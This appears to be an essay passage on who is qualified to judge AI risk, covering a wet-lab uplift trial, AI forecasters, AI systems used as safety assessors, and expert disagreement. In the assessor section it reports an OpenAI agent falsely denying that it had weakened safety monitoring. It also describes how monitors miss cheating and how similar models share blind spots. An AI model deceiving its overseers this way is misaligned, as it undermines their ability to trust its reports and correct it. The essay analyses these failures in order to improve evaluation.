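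A specialist also asks which threat model the trial tested. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, who would cause it and what stands in the way. In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), one of the trial's organisers says the trial directly covered only one threat model, in which a novice tries to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. An expert can recognise wrong advice and already has the manual skill that a novice lacks. The trial therefore gives little reassurance about a trained biologist with bad intentions.

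Evidence about what AI does for experts is mixed. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading agents the records of 20 real research projects, each cut off just before the scientists decided what to do next. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. Agents often showed that they had the relevant knowledge after a one-sentence hint, which suggests that a user who knows what to point out can get much more from the same model.

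The trial made the task easier than a real attempt by supplying materials and a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain. But it also made the task harder by limiting participants to eight weeks and barring them from asking anyone for help, while a determined attacker might have longer and know someone to ask.

Better models have made this kind of analysis more necessary. When models scored below experts on biology tests, developers could cite the low scores as evidence that the models gave little dangerous help. METR notes that high scores have removed that reassurance but don't show that models are dangerous, so someone has to run slower studies of what people can actually do. One such study, the Active Site trial, cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial.

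### AI as the risk assessor

The second argument is much stronger than it was a year ago, at least for forecasting. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test. In late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a public tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

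Judging risk often requires a different kind of forecast. A company deciding whether to release a model without a safety filter needs to know how much the release would change the chance of an attack. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that this is a conditional question, and that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Researchers there told Alexander that the newest systems were probably still worse at them than the best human forecasters.

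Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause. Suppose companies tend to remove filters only from models they already consider harmless. Attacks would then be rarer when a filter had been removed, even though removing it did nothing to prevent them. The institute is testing AI on causal questions with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one decision and watch what follows, which nobody can do with the release of a real model.

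AI forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters this summer put the chance of AI solving one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems in 2026 at only 5%. An OpenAI model seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, though formal validation could take several years. AI forecasters may therefore overestimate how long society has to prepare for a dangerous ability.

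AI systems already do some evaluation work, such as searching for leaked test questions and auditing other models' behaviour, and they are getting better at designing new tests. If they keep improving, they may soon do most of the routine work.

Using an AI system to look for faults is safer than relying on it to confirm that there are none. If a model reports that a safeguard fails on a particular request, an engineer can test that request. But if it reports no problems, the engineer can't easily tell whether the safeguard is sound, the search was poor or the model left something out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes a program that flagged possible cheating in tests where models could browse the web. People then reviewed every flagged run, which removes false alarms but doesn't reveal cheating that the program missed.

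The problem gets worse when a system assesses itself or a closely related system. Suppose a first check finds 90 of 100 faults. An independent second check that also finds 90% would leave one fault on average. But if the second checker is a copy of the first and shares its blind spot for five of the ten remaining faults, it will miss those five and a tenth of the other five, leaving 5.5 on average. Two clean reports from similar models are therefore much weaker evidence than two from independent checkers.

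AI assessors may also be dishonest, and we can't rely on a model's assurance that it is honest unless we already have reason to trust it. One of OpenAI's agents falsely denied having weakened the company's safety monitoring. Using another company's model as the assessor helps, though models trained on overlapping text may still share blind spots. Specialists can also plant known faults and count how many an AI assessor finds, to measure its skill without relying on its word. That still requires people who can invent realistic faults, and it measures only how well the assessor finds the kinds of faults they invented.

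An official with no background in AI risk who asks a model whether it is safe is in much the same position as the novices in the laboratory. Even if the model can provide a lot of information, the official may not ask the right follow-up question or notice which part of the answer is wrong.

### Experts in what?

The term "AI expert" covers people who know different things. A machine-learning researcher knows how developers train models and what may improve next. A virologist knows which laboratory steps usually fail. A safety engineer knows how people get around filters, and a forecaster knows how often confident predictions turn out wrong.

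Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would finish the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
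|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts. One possible reason is that experts forget how hard their own skills were to learn. The groups were small, so the ranking could change in another study, but the result is a good reason not to assume that people who know a subject well are good at forecasting it. But the superforecasters could not have designed the trial or explained why participants failed.

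A much larger gap appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran in 2022. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had months to argue and incentives to persuade each other, but the two groups hardly moved closer together. No one can score those forecasts yet, so the tournament doesn't show which group is right.

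Many people who build AI systems have not studied the main arguments about their dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of AI. Only 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract says only 21% had "heard of" it, which understates their familiarity with it. One in three were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people want.

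People who knew less about these ideas tended to worry less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems that are more able than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

The data give only modest support to that explanation. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. When Field gave participants short texts about AI risk, their views barely changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. Knowing a technical term is also an imperfect measure of understanding the problem. About half of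 the participants expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, including some who didn't know the name for that idea.

Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer, so we can't infer from the survey what AI researchers in general believe. It does show that people skilled at building AI systems often don't know the arguments about their risks. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine learning methods.

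### The case against the specialists

People trained in AI risk disagree widely about it, which may be a reason to doubt that the training produces reliable judgement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from 0%, from Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that there is no standard method for calculating the figure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock faced a similar puzzle in the 1980s, when respected Cold War analysts disagreed about nearly everything important. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that this led Tetlock to ask what "expert" even meant.

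A single number for the chance of doom deserves suspicion because no one can check it in time to learn from it, and because it combines guesses about technology, politics and human behaviour. Specialists have earned more trust when they claim that a particular filter fails, or that a particular study was too small, because other people can test those claims.

Selection is another problem. People who think AI might destroy humanity are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, so a survey of AI safety researchers will find a lot of concern however strong or weak the evidence is. The few safety researchers in Field's survey mostly came from a single fellowship programme, which also supported the survey. But people who think AI is harmless are more likely to build it, so AI companies and university laboratories are not neutral samples either.

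The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects to the whole debate about AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use the promise of a machine that will supposedly solve everything to justify almost any harm or expense today. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has dismissed concern about AI's energy use on the grounds that people won't cooperate to stop climate change anyway. AI Now thinks warnings about extinction also serve AI companies, by making their products sound all-powerful and supporting the idea of a race with China.

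Companies do have such interests, but they could gain from false reassurance as much as from false alarm. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, partly funded the Active Site trial and would presumably have welcomed a finding that AI gave little dangerous help. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began and kept the people judging the results from knowing which participants had used AI. These precautions made it harder for anyone's interests to affect the result, and readers can check whether other studies took the same precautions.

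AI Now's most serious charge is that talk of AGI displaces other people's expertise. When a hospital introduces AI, nurses know which shortcuts will harm patients, but companies and governments may listen first to people who know AI models. AI Now cites a paper in *Nature* that announced more than forty new materials from an automated laboratory. Two materials chemists soon pointed out systematic errors that the researchers had missed. This is a good reason not to let AI specialists speak for every field, but it is also a reason to keep specialists, because a general AI system, or a person who understands only AI, can miss errors that a chemist would notice.

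### Whose forecasts came true?

The recent record mostly contradicts some critics' claim that people who worry about AI have exaggerated how fast it would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. If the proposed Navier–Stokes proof holds up, that estimate was about 28 years too late.

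Todd was more bullish than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and other evidence is more favorable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, but 20 points too low on a hacking test.

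Todd scored test results, revenue and mathematical discoveries, none of which measure harm. Someone can correctly predict rapid progress and still be wrong about what people will do with it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds this pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that reason in writing, and AI agents. He also expected AI propaganda to surge and AI persuasion to strongly affect people's politics, but now accepts that both predictions were largely wrong.

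Forecasters in Todd's comparison underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while those in the laboratory trial overestimated how much it would help novices. Superforecasters were the least accurate in the first case and the most accurate in the second, perhaps because they tend to expect less change than other people do. That tendency may make their 0.38% estimate of extinction too low, but the virologists' error shows that specialists can also be too pessimistic.

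Forecasts about harm are easier to check when forecasters say in advance what evidence would change their estimates. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. The forecasters said they would raise it to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They expected only 7% to succeed with 2026 models, and a repeat of the trial could test that prediction long before 2028.
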